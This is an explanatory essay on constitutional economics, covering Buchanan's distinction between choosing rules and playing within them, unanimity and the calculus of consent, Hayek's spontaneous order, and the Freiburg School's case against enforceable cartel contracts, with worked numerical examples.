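# Rules of the game and play within them: constitutional economics and the framework for competition

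## Choosing rules and playing by them

Constitutional economics, or constitutional political economy, studies the rules under which people deal with one another, both how different rules work and how people come to adopt them. It owes most to the American economist James M. Buchanan (1919–2013), who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics in 1986. In *The domain of constitutional economics*, Buchanan (1990) distinguished the field from conventional economics by its interest in the choice of constraints. Economists ordinarily take the constraints on people as fixed and predict what they will do, whereas constitutional economists ask which constraints those people would do better to live under. In Buchanan's sense of the word, clubs, trade unions, companies and universities all have constitutions, as states do.

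Whether competition is good for people depends on what the competitors may do. Two bakers who compete on price and quality give a town better bread. If they may also burn down each other's shops, the town may end up with no bread. The bakers and their ambitions are the same in both cases, and only the rules of the game differ. These rules are the constraints that determine which actions people can take and what the consequences are. Economists often call such constraints institutions, a usage they owe largely to Douglass North, who included customs as well as laws.

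### The poker table

Buchanan liked to explain his central distinction with a game of poker. Before anyone deals, the players have to agree on whether to play stud or draw, what the stakes are and how to punish cheating. Buchanan called this constitutional choice. Once play begins, each player decides when to bet, bluff or fold, which he called post-constitutional choice. The German economist Viktor Vanberg (2015), in *Constitutional Political Economy*, describes two lines of inquiry that follow from this distinction. One can study how to play a given game well, or whether a change in the rules would give all the players a better game. Someone who loses every week could take lessons, but her winnings would then come from the other players. She could also propose lower stakes, and everyone might enjoy the game more.

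Buchanan put great weight on rules but seems never to have said what a rule is. Hamlin (2021), in *The rule of rules*, looked for a definition in Buchanan's published work, found none and supplied one. On Hamlin's account, a rule has recognised authority, which advice lacks. It guides what individuals do without fully determining it, so a rule that people sometimes break is still a rule. It also covers many people and many cases over time, so an instruction that changes with every case hardly counts. The definition does not include enforcement; people may enforce a rule in various ways or not at all.

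Hamlin also shows that the distinction between rules and play depends on the level at which one looks. A university issues regulations for staff and students under its own founding rules. It also operates under national law, which the legislature makes under a national constitution. A new statute on rents is therefore a rule for the landlord and a move in the game for the legislators who passed it. To classify something as a rule or a move, one has to specify whose choice is in question.

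Poker is a poor guide to politics in another respect. *The Efficacy of Arbitrary Rules* (2001), a chapter in the constitutional economics collection *Rules and Reason*, points out that nobody at a card table chooses the result, which comes from everyone's separate moves. A parliament that passes a budget does choose a result, by open vote, while acting within its rules. The chapter still distinguishes choosing rules from acting within them, because a vote on the budget differs from a vote on how to pass budgets. Markets fit the analogy better, since no one decides who ends up with what. But poker players can only redistribute the money they brought, whereas Friedrich Hayek described the market as a game of exchange that enlarges the pool as people play.

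### From Smith to Buchanan

Buchanan presented this as the revival of an old subject. Adam Smith had called political economy a branch of the science of a statesman or legislator, and had contrasted the legislator, who follows general principles, with the politician, who follows the events of the day. In a passage Vanberg quotes, Smith also wrote that every piece on the "great chess-board of human society" moves by a principle of its own, and that a lawmaker who ignores this will produce disorder. Later economists dropped the subject. Léon Walras, a founder of mathematical economics, remarked in 1874 that political economy as Smith defined it would be very interesting but would not be a science in the narrow sense.

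Buchanan got the idea from Frank Knight, who taught him at the University of Chicago, and Rutledge Vining, another of Knight's students and later Buchanan's colleague at the University of Virginia. Knight told economists in 1940 that their job was to help a society make rules of the game, in the form of law, for its economic life. Vining concluded that a legislature cannot directly choose a distribution of income or a steady level of employment; it can only amend statutes and administrative rules, and the outcome then depends on what millions of people do under them. He compared lawmakers to players who have stopped their game to consider changing its rules.

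It is doubtful how much of this comes from Smith. Rasmussen (2025), in *Adam Smith and the Prudence of a Legislator*, finds only two references to a legislator's science in everything Smith wrote, and argues that Smith did not believe in a universal one. Smith thought that different stages of society needed different laws. He condemned primogeniture, the rule by which the eldest son inherits the whole estate, as contrary to nature and justice, yet he judged it reasonable in feudal times, when a divided estate could not defend itself. He also wanted free trade, but warned against introducing it all at once. Rasmussen's case is persuasive, but it weakens the claim that the distinction between choosing rules and playing by them comes from Smith more than it weakens the distinction itself. Vining and Buchanan needed from Smith only the habit of asking how laws shape what people do, not a single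 best code for every society.

Knight observed that all players have an interest in the game itself, and so in general obedience to its rules, but each also wants to win and so has a reason to cheat. He added that this conflict is far more acute when players change the rules, because each can push for the version that favors him. For example, a manufacturer who would never smuggle may lobby hard for a tariff.

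Rule-making has a further weakness, which Vanberg (2026), in *Political Economy with a Normative Purpose*, takes from Buchanan's later work. Someone who devises a better rule for everybody does all the work but shares the benefit with the entire community, whereas someone who wins a privilege keeps the proceeds. Good rules are in this sense a public good, and self-interest alone will produce too few of them. Buchanan resorted to ethics, arguing that citizens have a duty to take part in the argument about rules. His answer is honest but weak, because his theory otherwise expects people to follow their interests.

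### Property, contract and the rule of law

Three legal ideas recur in nearly every account of the rules a market needs. Property gives an owner the right to use a thing, to keep others away from it, and to sell it or give it away. A contract is a promise that a court will enforce. It allows trade across time, so a farmer can sell in March the wheat she will harvest in August. The rule of law means government by general, known rules that bind rulers as well as subjects. Without it, property and contract depend on the ruler's goodwill, and a farmer has little reason to fill her barn if the king may seize the grain whenever he is short of money.

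In a chapter on public debt in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith wrote that commerce and manufactures can seldom flourish for long where people do not feel secure in their possessions, where the law does not support contracts, and where the state does not regularly make debtors pay if they are able to. He was explaining why merchants lend to governments. Merchants who trust a government to protect their property in ordinary times also trust it to use that property in an emergency. In the violent feudal age, by contrast, Smith wrote that landowners hid their savings, and people found ownerless treasure so often that it was an important part of the sovereign's revenue. Hidden savings could not finance trade. Smith gave no figures for the contrast, and his word "seldom" allows for exceptions.

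These rules also make it possible to infer that a trade has benefited the people who made it. Suppose Ann gives Ben six eggs for a loaf of bread. Economists conclude that both are better off, and Buchanan held that their agreement is the only evidence for this, since no outsider can measure what the eggs and bread are worth to each of them. Such an exchange is called positive-sum because it leaves the parties together better off than before. But the conclusion holds only if Ann was free to keep her eggs and knew what she was getting. The victim of an armed robber also chooses to hand over her purse, and may be right to do so, but the robber has removed the option of keeping both the purse and her life, so her consent is not evidence of mutual gain. Fraud undermines the inference for a different reason, which is that the buyer agrees to one thing and receives another.

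Buchanan counted an exchange as mutually beneficial only if it involved neither force nor fraud. As Vanberg notes in his 2015 survey, economists who praise "the market" therefore assume, often without saying so, a framework that excludes both. That framework has to include property rights, because taking something is theft only if it belongs to someone else. Even then, a voluntary exchange can be presumed to benefit only the two parties. A tannery and its customers may all gain from a sale while the tannery's waste pollutes the drinking water of a village downstream.

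### Trade or raid

A small example shows what a rule can add. Two neighbours, Ann and Ben, must each decide whether to trade or raid without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the payoffs, Ann's first.

| | Ben trades | Ben raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann trades** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann raids** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben trades, Ann gets 3 by trading and 4 by raiding. If Ben raids, she gets 0 by trading and 1 by raiding. Raiding is her dominant strategy, meaning that it is better for her whatever Ben does, and the same holds for Ben. So both raid and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had traded. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Raiding reduces the total as well as redistributing it, because a lone raider gains 1 compared with peaceful trade while the victim loses 3. A promise to trade is not enough to change the outcome, because even if Ann believes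 Ben will keep his word, she does better by raiding him.

A rule now sets a fine of 2 for raiding, and the enforcer catches and fines a raider with probability *p*, so the average fine per raid is 2*p*. If the neighbour trades, raiding brings 4 − 2*p* on average and trading brings 3. If the neighbour raids, raiding brings 1 − 2*p* and trading brings 0. Trading is better in both cases, and so is the dominant strategy, exactly when 2*p* is greater than 1, that is, when *p* is above one half. At least for people who care only about averages, deterrence depends on the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it, so a fine of 10 would work with any probability above one tenth.

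Suppose each neighbour pays *c* towards enforcement. Under the rule both trade and each keeps 3 − *c*, while without it both raid and each gets 1. Both would therefore choose the rule beforehand if *c* is less than 2. The fine then makes them richer by deterring raids, even though neither ever has to pay it.

Buchanan observed that such a choice looks bizarre in ordinary economics, because its models treat having more options as always better for the chooser. Ann votes to make one of her own options worse because she is giving up her raids in exchange for Ben giving up his. Like Knight's card player, she can vote for the rule in the evening and wish the next morning that it applied only to Ben, without contradicting herself.

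### What the example leaves open

Brennan and Buchanan (1985) complained in *The Reason of Rules* that most of us play such games without understanding how the rules came into being, how to enforce them or how to change them. The example has the same gaps, because it assumes a rule, an honest enforcer and a guarantee that the rule will not change.

Ann and Ben agree easily because they are equals. Suppose Ann is stronger and gets 2 from mutual raiding, while Ben still gets 1. The rule would still lead both to trade, but Ann now accepts it only if her share of the cost is below 1, while Ben will accept any share up to 2. She can therefore refuse the rule until he agrees to bear most of the cost. Buchanan judged a rule by whether everyone who must live under it could agree to it. Agreement is more likely when people cannot foresee whom the rule will favour.

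An enforcer strong enough to fine raiders is also strong enough to rob traders. Even a weak enforcer may take bribes. A raider who faces a fine of 2 will prefer to pay a smaller bribe, and if the bribe is below 1, raiding is profitable again even if she is caught every time. Neighbours who meet year after year might manage without an enforcer by refusing to deal with anyone who has raided them. Habit helps too. Hamlin stresses that real rule-following is a disposition to keep rules without recalculating each time. The neighbours in the table don't have this disposition, but where most people do, enforcement can take little effort.

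It is easier for interested parties to rewrite a rule in their favor when the losses are spread over many people. Suppose Ann obtains an exemption from the fine for raiding. She raids, and Ben, who still faces the fine, does best to go on trading. Ann's payoff rises from 3 to 4 and Ben's falls from 3 to 0, so Ben would fight the exemption hard. But if the same loss were spread over three thousand people, each would lose only 0.001 and few would bother to find out about the exemption, while Ann would still have every reason to ask for it.

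The same questions arise for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks, including transactions, with little human direction. They too can pursue their goals by honest trade or by force and fraud, and someone must choose, enforce and protect the rules they act under.

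## Buchanan: rules justified by agreement

Buchanan held that the people who have to live under a set of rules are the only proper judges of it. Vanberg calls this premise normative individualism. It does not require anyone to be selfish, since a citizen may care a great deal about her neighbours and choose according to her own estimate of their welfare. Brennan and Buchanan reject any source of value outside individuals, including natural rights, the will of God and the supposed ends of the state.

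They contrast politics with a jury. Jurors try to determine whether the accused committed the crime, a fact that does not depend on what they think. Their agreement is only evidence of that fact, and a single expert judge might do better. Citizens choosing a tax rule have no such fact to find, so no expert could replace their agreement. In *James Buchanan and the Economics of Anarchy* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan sums up his co-author's view that arrangements are fair or efficient because people chose them unanimously in the right setting, rather than chosen because they are fair or efficient.

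### Wicksell's test

Buchanan took the test of unanimity from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, whose 1896 dissertation on public finance he found by chance in 1948. Wicksell thought it unjust to make someone pay for a public project that does not benefit him. Each person is the best judge of his own benefit, so only unanimous approval can prove that everyone gains. Wicksell added that if a project is worth its cost, there must be some way of dividing the cost that everyone would approve.

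For example, three villagers might consider a bridge that costs 90, with each contributing 30. The bridge is worth 40 to the first villager, 35 to the second and 5 to the third. A majority would vote to build it, although it is worth only 80 in total. Under a unanimity rule, the third villager would refuse, and no other division of the cost would win everyone's agreement, because the bridge costs more than it is worth to all three together. If the bridge were worth 60, 40 and 20 instead, the third villager would still refuse to pay 30, but contributions of 45, 30 and 15 would leave everyone better off.

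But the third villager may now pretend the bridge is worth nothing to him, hoping to cross it for free. In practice, Wicksell settled for approximate unanimity. Vanberg notes that this leaves an awkward gap between a strict test of justice and a looser rule for everyday use. Buchanan closed the gap by requiring the villagers to agree unanimously on the rule for deciding about bridges, rather than on each bridge. The rule will sometimes go against each of them, but each may still expect to do better under it over the years than if anyone could block anything. A majority decision made under the agreed rule can then be legitimate even if it wastes money.

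### How many must consent?

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and his colleague Gordon Tullock worked out what rule people would choose. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* describes a person who weighs two costs to decide how many members of her group should have to consent before the group acts.

External costs are the uncompensated harm that other people's decisions do to her. They are highest when any single member can act for everyone. In a town where any resident could order repairs to his own street at all taxpayers' expense, each would order too many because he would pay only a small share of the bill. As more people have to agree, fewer decisions go against her, and under unanimity these costs fall to zero because she can veto any decision that would harm her.

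Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. They rise slowly at first as more people are required to agree, because the others can turn to someone else if one person asks for too much. They rise sharply close to unanimity, because everyone's consent is then essential and each person can hold out for the whole gain.

Buchanan and Tullock drew these costs as curves without numbers. Suppose a group has ten members, *K* of whom must consent. Let the external cost be 100(1 − *K*/10)² and the decision cost be *K*². The last column shows the total cost when the 100 in the external cost is replaced with 400.

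| *K* | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total with 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 82 | 325 |
| 3 | 49 | 9 | 58 | 205 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 125 |
| 6 | 16 | 36 | 52 | 100 |
| 8 | 4 | 64 | 68 | 80 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the first case the total is (10 − *K*)² + *K*². Its slope, 2*K* − 2(10 − *K*), is zero at *K* = 5, where the total is lowest. With 400 in place of 100, the slope is 2*K* − 8(10 − *K*), which is zero at *K* = 8. So she wants more consents when others can do her more harm. She would insist on all ten only if the 100 rose above 1,900, because the tenth consent adds 19 to the decision cost and has to save more than that.

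A simple majority of six is nearly the best rule in the first case and a poor one in the second, so it has no special standing. Buchanan and Tullock remarked that 51 per cent does not seem much better than 49, and concluded that a sensible group would adopt several rules, with strict ones for decisions that could take away someone's property and looser ones for schools or fire protection. Zoning was their example of the strict kind. A town may need the consent of nearly all the owners nearby to allow a new use for one plot.

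She can use the same arithmetic to judge whether something should be decided collectively at all. Suppose that leaving an activity to private choice would cost her 60 in harm from her neighbours. With the first set of costs, collective decisions improve on that only if the rule requires between three and seven consents. With the second set, no rule brings the total below 80, so she would keep the activity out of politics. We therefore can't tell whether a government should take something over without knowing how that government would decide.

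The exact answers depend on the formulas, and *K*² probably understates the cost of reaching unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in a large group the cost of bargaining might approach infinity, once one counts the bargains that people fail to strike. These costs are the only argument for majority rule in their theory. In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they show that if bargaining were free, a rational person would never give up her veto.

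### The veil of uncertainty

Buchanan argued that people are less likely to disagree about *K* than about bridges, even though they have different things to fear from politics, because they know much less about how a rule will affect them. Brennan and Buchanan give the example of a dairy farmer who would fight a cut in the support price for milk because he would certainly lose by it. The same farmer might accept a rule that ended political interference with all prices. He would lose his subsidy but pay less for other things, and he cannot easily tell whether he would gain or lose overall. Because rules apply to many cases and last a long time, it is harder for people to see where their own interest lies. Brennan and Buchanan call this the veil of uncertainty.

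The American philosopher John Rawls had imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are. In Buchanan's account, people know their own identities and are uncertain only about how a general and lasting rule will affect them. Real people can be in that position, and those who draft rules can increase the uncertainty by making the rules more general and harder to repeal.

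Uncertainty also makes people cautious. Almost everyone would reject a rule that picked one citizen by lot and let him decide whom to imprison and for how long. Everyone would have the same chance of being picked, but they could lose far more under someone else's arbitrary power than they could gain from having it themselves.

Someone who wanted a constitution that favoured her own side would have to predict which issues would come up and how each rule would settle them, find a rule that served her better across all those issues, and then get everyone else to accept it. Buchanan and Tullock thought the need for everyone's acceptance ruled out special privileges, but it does so only because they assumed unanimity at the founding stage. They explained that without this assumption they would have needed a rule for choosing the rule, and another for choosing that one, without end.

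Some people can predict quite well how a rule will affect them, even behind the veil, as a large landowner can with a permanent land tax. Buchanan and Tullock conceded that their analysis has little relevance to a society so sharply divided by class, race or religion that one coalition can expect to remain dominant. They thought some movement between groups would be enough to prevent this, but many constitutions date from times when there was very little such movement.

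### From anarchy to the state

*The Calculus of Consent* starts with people who already own things. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan asked how they could come to own anything, and he stopped assuming that they meet as equals. In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, he imagined two people of unequal strength and skill on an island without law. Each divides his effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing the other's. Eventually neither can gain by dividing his own effort differently. Buchanan, following the economist Winston Bush, called the resulting division of goods the natural distribution. It is fairly predictable, so each person knows what he brings to a bargain.

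In anarchy, two people each waste effort on guarding and stealing. Both would gain from a pact to do less of it, which Buchanan called a disarmament contract. In his example in a later chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, person A ends up with 10 units in anarchy and person B with 2. After the contract, they have 15 and 7.

Sometimes a mutual promise to stop stealing is not enough to secure agreement. Say Ann would produce 15 and Ben 3 if neither stole, while in anarchy Ben's thefts leave Ann with 10 and him with 5. Ben would reject a rule that everyone keeps what he produces, because he would have 3 instead of 5. If Ann first gives him 3, they end up with 12 and 6, and both prefer that to anarchy. Buchanan concluded, to the surprise of some of his admirers, that agreement among self-interested people need not lead to John Locke's principle that people own what they produce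 by their labour, and that some redistribution may have to come first. According to an essay on the book at Econlib, an economics website, the parties are equal only in that each is free to say yes or no.

Two people can keep such a contract going by themselves, because each knows that if he cheats, the other will too. In a large group, one person's theft has almost no effect on what everybody else does, so each is tempted to steal, and the group needs an enforcer. Buchanan called this enforcer the protective state and compared it to the referee whom two boys appoint after they have divided their marbles and settled the rules of their game. The referee applies the rules and has no say in who owns which marbles. Ideally, the protective state only finds out whether someone has violated a right and imposes the penalty, without making any choices.

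The productive state consists of the institutions, chiefly a legislature, through which citizens pay for things they want in common. Unlike the protective state, it has to make choices, and the cost model of 1962 applies to it. Buchanan thought much confusion came from mixing up the two, as when judges redefine rights they are supposed to enforce. But the founding contract covers both. A poor man who gains little from disarmament may sign if the contract also promises that a progressive income tax will pay for public goods. On this view, the tax does not violate the property rights of the rich, because they received those rights in the same bargain.

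Buchanan admitted that real enforcement is never mechanical, and that there is no obvious way to restrain the enforcer. Brennan thinks he had a blind spot here. Buchanan insisted that politicians are as self-interested as merchants, but he had no comparable account of how judges and police might fail.

### Temptation over time

*The Reason of Rules* adds an argument about successive decisions. People often restrict their own future choices. In Brennan and Buchanan's example, Robinson Crusoe sleeps where the morning tide will wake him because he does not trust himself to get up. They argue that voters have better reason than Crusoe to limit what they can choose later.

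A voter has to choose between two policies. One gives her a safe 600. The other leads to a second vote, which may produce a result worth 1,000 to her or a much worse one. If the decisions were hers alone, she could rely on herself to choose well the second time and would take the second policy. But she does not know why her present allies support it, and some of them may want the bad result. If she thinks the two results are equally likely, and the bad one is worth nothing, the second policy is worth 500 and she votes for the safe 600. A constitutional rule that raised the chance of the good result above 0.6 would change her vote. Similarly, she may be willing to pay taxes now to retire public debt, but only if something stops the next parliament from borrowing the money again. Such a rule also restricts her less than Crusoe's trick restricts him, because it mostly binds other people.

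Uncertainty about their own future positions makes citizens more impartial when they choose rules, but uncertainty about what other voters will do makes them more short-sighted when they vote under those rules.

Brennan and Buchanan applied the idea to taxes. Suppose people take ten years to adjust fully to a higher rate, by moving their investments or finding loopholes, while those who set the rate look only five years ahead. Governments will then set higher rates than they would if they looked ten years ahead, possibly so high that a lower rate would eventually raise more money. Both periods are assumptions, and Brennan and Buchanan acknowledged that in the few studies available to them, taxpayers responded much less than this extreme outcome requires. The claim that voting shortens people's horizons is more plausible than the extreme outcome they derived from it.

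### Consent that nobody gave

No living person signed this contract, as Buchanan acknowledged. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* he also granted that a founder's promise would place little moral obligation on his descendants. He asked instead whether each person's position is about as good as what she could expect if everyone renegotiated the rules today. People whose positions fall short of this are less likely to obey willingly, so the same police will secure less obedience. In his illustration, which uses invented figures, violations rise from 0.001 to 0.01 per cent of all behaviour when sons inherit a settlement that their fathers made. Evidence could refute his claim about when people will obey, but the claim leaves open whether they ought to.

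The political economist Michael Munger defends a moral version in a 2026 essay for Econlib. He accepts that hypothetical agreement cannot turn coercion into consent, and he endorses the economist Randall Holcombe's warning that taxation does not become exchange merely because the government spends the money on services. In Munger's view, hypothetical agreement provides a standard for judging coercion. He argues that force applying general rules that everyone could reasonably endorse differs morally from force that nobody could justify to its victims. Vanberg concedes much the same, writing that citizens would hardly pay their taxes without the threat of force and that the comparison with exchange concerns only where the state's right to use force comes from.

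This more modest claim is defensible, but it weakens Buchanan's first premise. If only individuals can judge what is good for them, it is unclear who can say what they could reasonably endorse. Buchanan and Tullock's partial answer was to treat an economist's proposal as a hypothesis that everyone would gain. People confirm it by unanimously supporting the proposal once it includes compensation for the losers. But most legislatures use majority rule, which Buchanan and Tullock admitted removes this test, because a majority that can act alone has no need to seek the compromises that would bring everyone in.

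Another objection is that most states began when the strong subdued the weak. Brennan and Buchanan accept this, but reply that a rule's origin does not settle whether people could agree to it now, and that anyone who thinks it does must favour revolution almost everywhere. This is a fair answer about institutions such as courts, which may serve people well whoever founded them. It is less convincing about who owns what, because people agree to a change if it improves on what they would otherwise have, and what they would otherwise have may depend on who holds the weapons.

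Following this reasoning, Buchanan wrote that if some people are strong enough to overpower the rest, the disarmament contract may resemble slavery, with the weak working for the strong and keeping a little more than they would have under anarchy. He included this case to make the theory fully general, not to recommend it. Still, both sides gain from such a contract, so mutual gain cannot be enough to make a rule just. The veil of uncertainty would exclude the contract, since few people would risk being the slave, but the 1975 book deliberately does without the veil. Buchanan never fully combined the fairness that uncertainty provides with a realistic account of unequal power.

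Unanimity also gives a veto to whoever profits from the existing rules. If a tariff earns a manufacturer 10 and costs consumers 15, they can all agree to abolish it, but only if the consumers pay him at least 10 to give up a privilege he perhaps should never have had. Buchanan answered that "we start from here", meaning that any reform has to begin with the existing rules, whether or not one approves of them. Brennan recalls that Buchanan himself favoured confiscatory taxes on large inheritances, but doubts that a unanimous contract would ever include them.

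Buchanan also argued that the privileged may give up some of their advantage out of self-interest. Suppose A and B still have 15 and 7, but A comes to believe that in anarchy they would now get 6 each. He may then accept 13 and 9 to make what he keeps more secure. At 7, B would lose only 1 if order collapsed, so A can no longer count on him to respect it. In a large society, A worries that the enforcer will tire of defending such an unequal division. The argument explains reform where the balance of power has already shifted, but it gives the privileged no reason to concede anything to people who are still weak.

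Vanberg's remedy for privilege is to govern the choice of rules with other rules that discourage people from seeking special advantages. This is sensible, but someone has to adopt those rules too. Munger's maxim that "rules deserve a presumption, not worship" is more practical. Old rules may contain information and compromises that a reformer cannot see, so the reformer normally bears the burden of proof, and can meet it by showing that a rule protects injustice or privilege.

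Brennan questions whether agreement is enough to justify a rule. In a large electorate one vote almost never decides anything, so people can vote for whatever sounds admirable, including constitutional clauses that would do them no good. He suspects this helps explain the long lists of rights in modern constitutions. If he is right, even a unanimous vote might show only that a rule is popular. He also asks why only chosen rules should count. Buchanan thought deference to inherited rules was servile, whereas Hayek respected rules that had developed without anyone choosing them and doubted that people know enough to design better ones from scratch.

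## Hayek and the Freiburg School: general rules and policed competition

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian economist who later taught in London, Chicago and Freiburg, started from the fact that any one person knows very little. A factory manager knows which machine is about to break down, and a merchant knows which supplier can deliver tomorrow. No planner could collect all such facts before they changed. He therefore asked how people can use knowledge that nobody has in full.

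Part of Hayek's answer was the price system. Sugden (2024), in *Hayek, Buchanan and the justification of the market*, retells Hayek's example of tin. When someone finds a new use for the metal, its price rises, and canners on the other side of the world, who have never heard of the new use, buy less tin or switch to a substitute. Those who can most easily do without tin cut back the most, although no official could have identified them. Sugden adds that this depends on people seeking profit and on rules that let newcomers into the market.

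### Order without a plan

Hayek called the result a spontaneous order, a pattern that arises from people following certain rules, without anyone arranging it. Butler (2026), in *Hayek's Law, Legislation and Liberty*, repeats Hayek's simple example of a path across a field. People taking a short cut tread where the grass is already flat, and eventually there is a path that nobody set out to make. In an organisation, such as an army or a company, someone chooses the goal and assigns tasks. A market economy contains many organisations, but no one directs the whole.

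Not every rule produces an order. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek (1982) imagines a society in which everybody tries to kill any person he meets, or runs away on sight. Behaviour there would be perfectly regular, but cooperation would be impossible. Whether an order forms therefore depends on the content of the rules, though not necessarily on their origin. Hayek explicitly accepted that a spontaneous order could rest entirely on designed rules, because a parliament can write a law of contract without knowing who will sign which contracts.

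Hayek accepted that governments may improve the general rules and provide services, but he rejected isolated commands. If an official orders one cannery to keep buying as much tin as before to save jobs there, some other buyer, who may have no substitute, must go short, and the official has no idea who that is. He concluded that such commands can never improve a spontaneous order. His argument supports a strong presumption against them, but "never" goes too far, since officials sometimes know enough, for example when a flood cuts off a town.

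### Rules of just conduct

A market order rests on what Hayek called rules of just conduct. These rules have to be general, by which he meant that they apply to an unknown number of future cases. A law for everyone whose fingerprints fit a certain formula is not general in this sense, because it applies to only one person even though it is worded abstractly.

Nearly all of Hayek's general rules are prohibitions. A baker told not to steal can still spend her day as she likes, unlike one told to bake forty loaves by noon. Hayek noted a few exceptions, such as children's duties to their parents and the English common law duty to help people in danger on the high seas.

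The rules are also independent of any particular purpose. The law of theft protects a monk's prayer book and a gambler's cards alike, whereas a company's instructions to its night porter make sense only given what the company wants from a porter.

Such rules give each person a protected domain in which she can act without permission. They specify how people acquire, transfer and lose things, rather than assigning particular things to particular people, so anyone can work out from the facts what belongs to whom. This lets people use knowledge that is scattered among them. A farmer who knows which field is hers can act on what she alone knows about its soil, even if the legislator knows nothing about the field. Hayek thought every large market society had relied on the three laws that the Scottish philosopher David Hume identified: stable possession, transfer by consent and the keeping of promises.

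The rules cannot forbid all harm. A shopkeeper suffers when his customers leave for a better shop, but he never had a right to their business. For the same reason, Hayek held that only conduct, not the distribution that results from it, can be just or unjust. A rise in the price of tin, for example, may ruin a canner even though nobody has treated him unjustly.

Hayek wanted a minimum income for people who could not earn enough in the market. Sugden argues that Hayek and Buchanan nevertheless missed how much the case for the market depends on social insurance. The criticism fits Buchanan's own test of whether people would agree to the rules, because they will more readily accept rules that may ruin them through no fault of their own if they will not be left destitute.

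Hayek tested whether a rule is just by asking whether people could apply it to everyone without contradicting the other rules they accept. He took this test from Immanuel Kant and stressed that it is negative, meaning that it can show that a rule is unjust but not that a rule is just. Several different legal systems might pass it. The test also allows some rules that Hayek would have disliked. A law that closes all shops on Sundays is a general prohibition, yet it places a greater burden on observant Jewish shopkeepers, who already close on Saturdays. Hayek could object that the law invades the shopkeepers' protected domain, but that objection depends on a view of what the domain should include, which generality alone does not provide.

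### Grown law

Hayek believed that people followed rules long before they could put them into words, and that law is much older than legislation. Early judges settled disputes by asking what each party could reasonably have expected given local customs, and so gradually stated those customs as principles rather than inventing rules. Groups that happened to have suitable rules prospered, and others copied them, even if no one understood why the rules worked.

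Hayek concluded that legislation must sometimes replace whole sections of case law. He called case law "a sort of one-way street", because a judge who overturns a settled rule disappoints people who relied on it, whereas a legislature can announce a change in advance. He also noted that the law between master and servant and between landlord and tenant had favoured masters and landlords, the groups from which judges came.

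Medieval Iceland shows what custom can do on its own. Kliemt (2024), in *The nature and significance of the political ideal*, describes a population of more than 50,000 with elaborate laws, an official who recited them at the annual assembly, and no state. The law influenced bystanders somewhat, but it hardly influenced people whose loyalties bound them to one side of a dispute. Kliemt infers that law can exist without a state, but that a state is needed to enforce it equally and with certainty.

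### Deference or agreement

In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan wrote that he had no faith in social evolution, which could as easily produce a dilemma as a paradise. The raiding between neighbours in the earlier example, for instance, can last for generations although both would be better off without it. A rule's survival is therefore weak evidence that people would choose it.

Buchanan took up the point again in *Hayek and the Forces of History*, his review of Hayek's last book, *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He agreed that a market needs no director, but thought Hayek had wrongly extended this insight from trade within the rules to the rules themselves, which Adam Smith had never done. He asked whether economists should treat people who seek political privileges as a passing aberration of evolution, or try to stop them. Peart and Levy (2008), in *Discussion, construction and evolution*,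 trace the quarrel to a difference over public debate. Buchanan wanted citizens to discuss their constitutional order and, if necessary, change it, whereas Hayek thought it best left unarticulated.

*Hayek's Legacy and the Future of Liberal Thought* (Vanberg, 1994) uses tennis to explain another gap in Hayek's theory. Anyone who knows the rules of a tournament can predict what sort of player will win it. Unless the rules are specified, "the successful survive" means only that the survivors survive. Market competition rewards good service because the law excludes force and fraud. Rival customs have often competed without such a law, and Hayek himself admitted that groups had often displaced one another violently, so a custom may have spread because its followers were good at war. Hayek denied that survival makes a tradition good, remarking that cockroaches have survived too, but without some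 link between survival and merit, his history gives no reason to defer to tradition.

Vanberg proposes judging rules by whether they benefit the people who live under them, a standard he finds throughout Hayek's work. This resolves much of the dispute. In the 1930s and 1940s Hayek called for a rational framework of law and compared the liberal to a gardener who creates good conditions for growth.

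The remaining disagreement between Hayek and Buchanan is about evidence. Unanimous consent to a new rule shows that people expect to gain from it, and they may be mistaken. An old rule has at least been applied to cases that its critics have not thought of. But Hayek observed that morals and customs develop by experiment, because individuals can depart from them and others can see what happens, while uniform law does not permit such trials. His case for deferring to old rules is therefore weakest for those the state enforces, which are the ones Buchanan most wanted to test by agreement.

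### Contracts that abolish competition

In Freiburg in the 1930s, the economist Walter Eucken (1891–1950) and the jurist Franz Böhm (1895–1977) came to the question of rules after watching German industry organise itself into cartels, agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output. Their doctrine, ordoliberalism, holds that the state should set and police the framework of competition but not steer its results. Hayek felt close to them, and when he took a chair at Freiburg in 1962 he promised to continue Eucken's tradition.

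In *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation*, a 1949 essay, Eucken (2006) argued that the state was active even in the age of laissez-faire. Governments had written strict laws on property, contracts, companies and patents, and every business dealt with those laws daily. But they had neglected the economic order itself, which they expected to develop well on its own. According to *Walter Eucken* (Karsten, 1992), Eucken believed that an economy left alone in this way degenerates into monopoly.

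A numerical example shows how contract law can help bring this about. Three paper mills each sell 30 tons at a price of 11. A ton costs 8 to make, so each mill earns 90. They then agree to sell only 20 tons each, which raises the price to 14 and each mill's profit to 120. But a mill that secretly sells 40 tons brings the price down to 12 and earns 160, while the other two earn only 80 each. Each mill is therefore tempted to cheat, and the cartel will probably collapse. If a court enforces a contractual penalty of more than 40, cheating no longer pays and the cartel holds.

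Germany's supreme court allowed this in 1897, when it upheld the penalties that a cartel of Saxon wood-pulp producers had imposed on a member for selling outside the cartel. The court treated the agreement as an ordinary exercise of freedom of contract, which the ordoliberals saw as the central error. The mills face the same dilemma as the two neighbours who raid each other, and an enforced promise solves it in the same way, but buyers who never agreed to the promise pay higher prices. Böhm's ideal was a "private law society", in which people deal with one another as legal equals and nobody governs anyone else by private means. A cartel uses private law to gain that sort of power over its customers. Eucken and Böhm therefore argued that freedom of contract must not include the freedom to make contracts that abolish competition.

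### Eucken's principles

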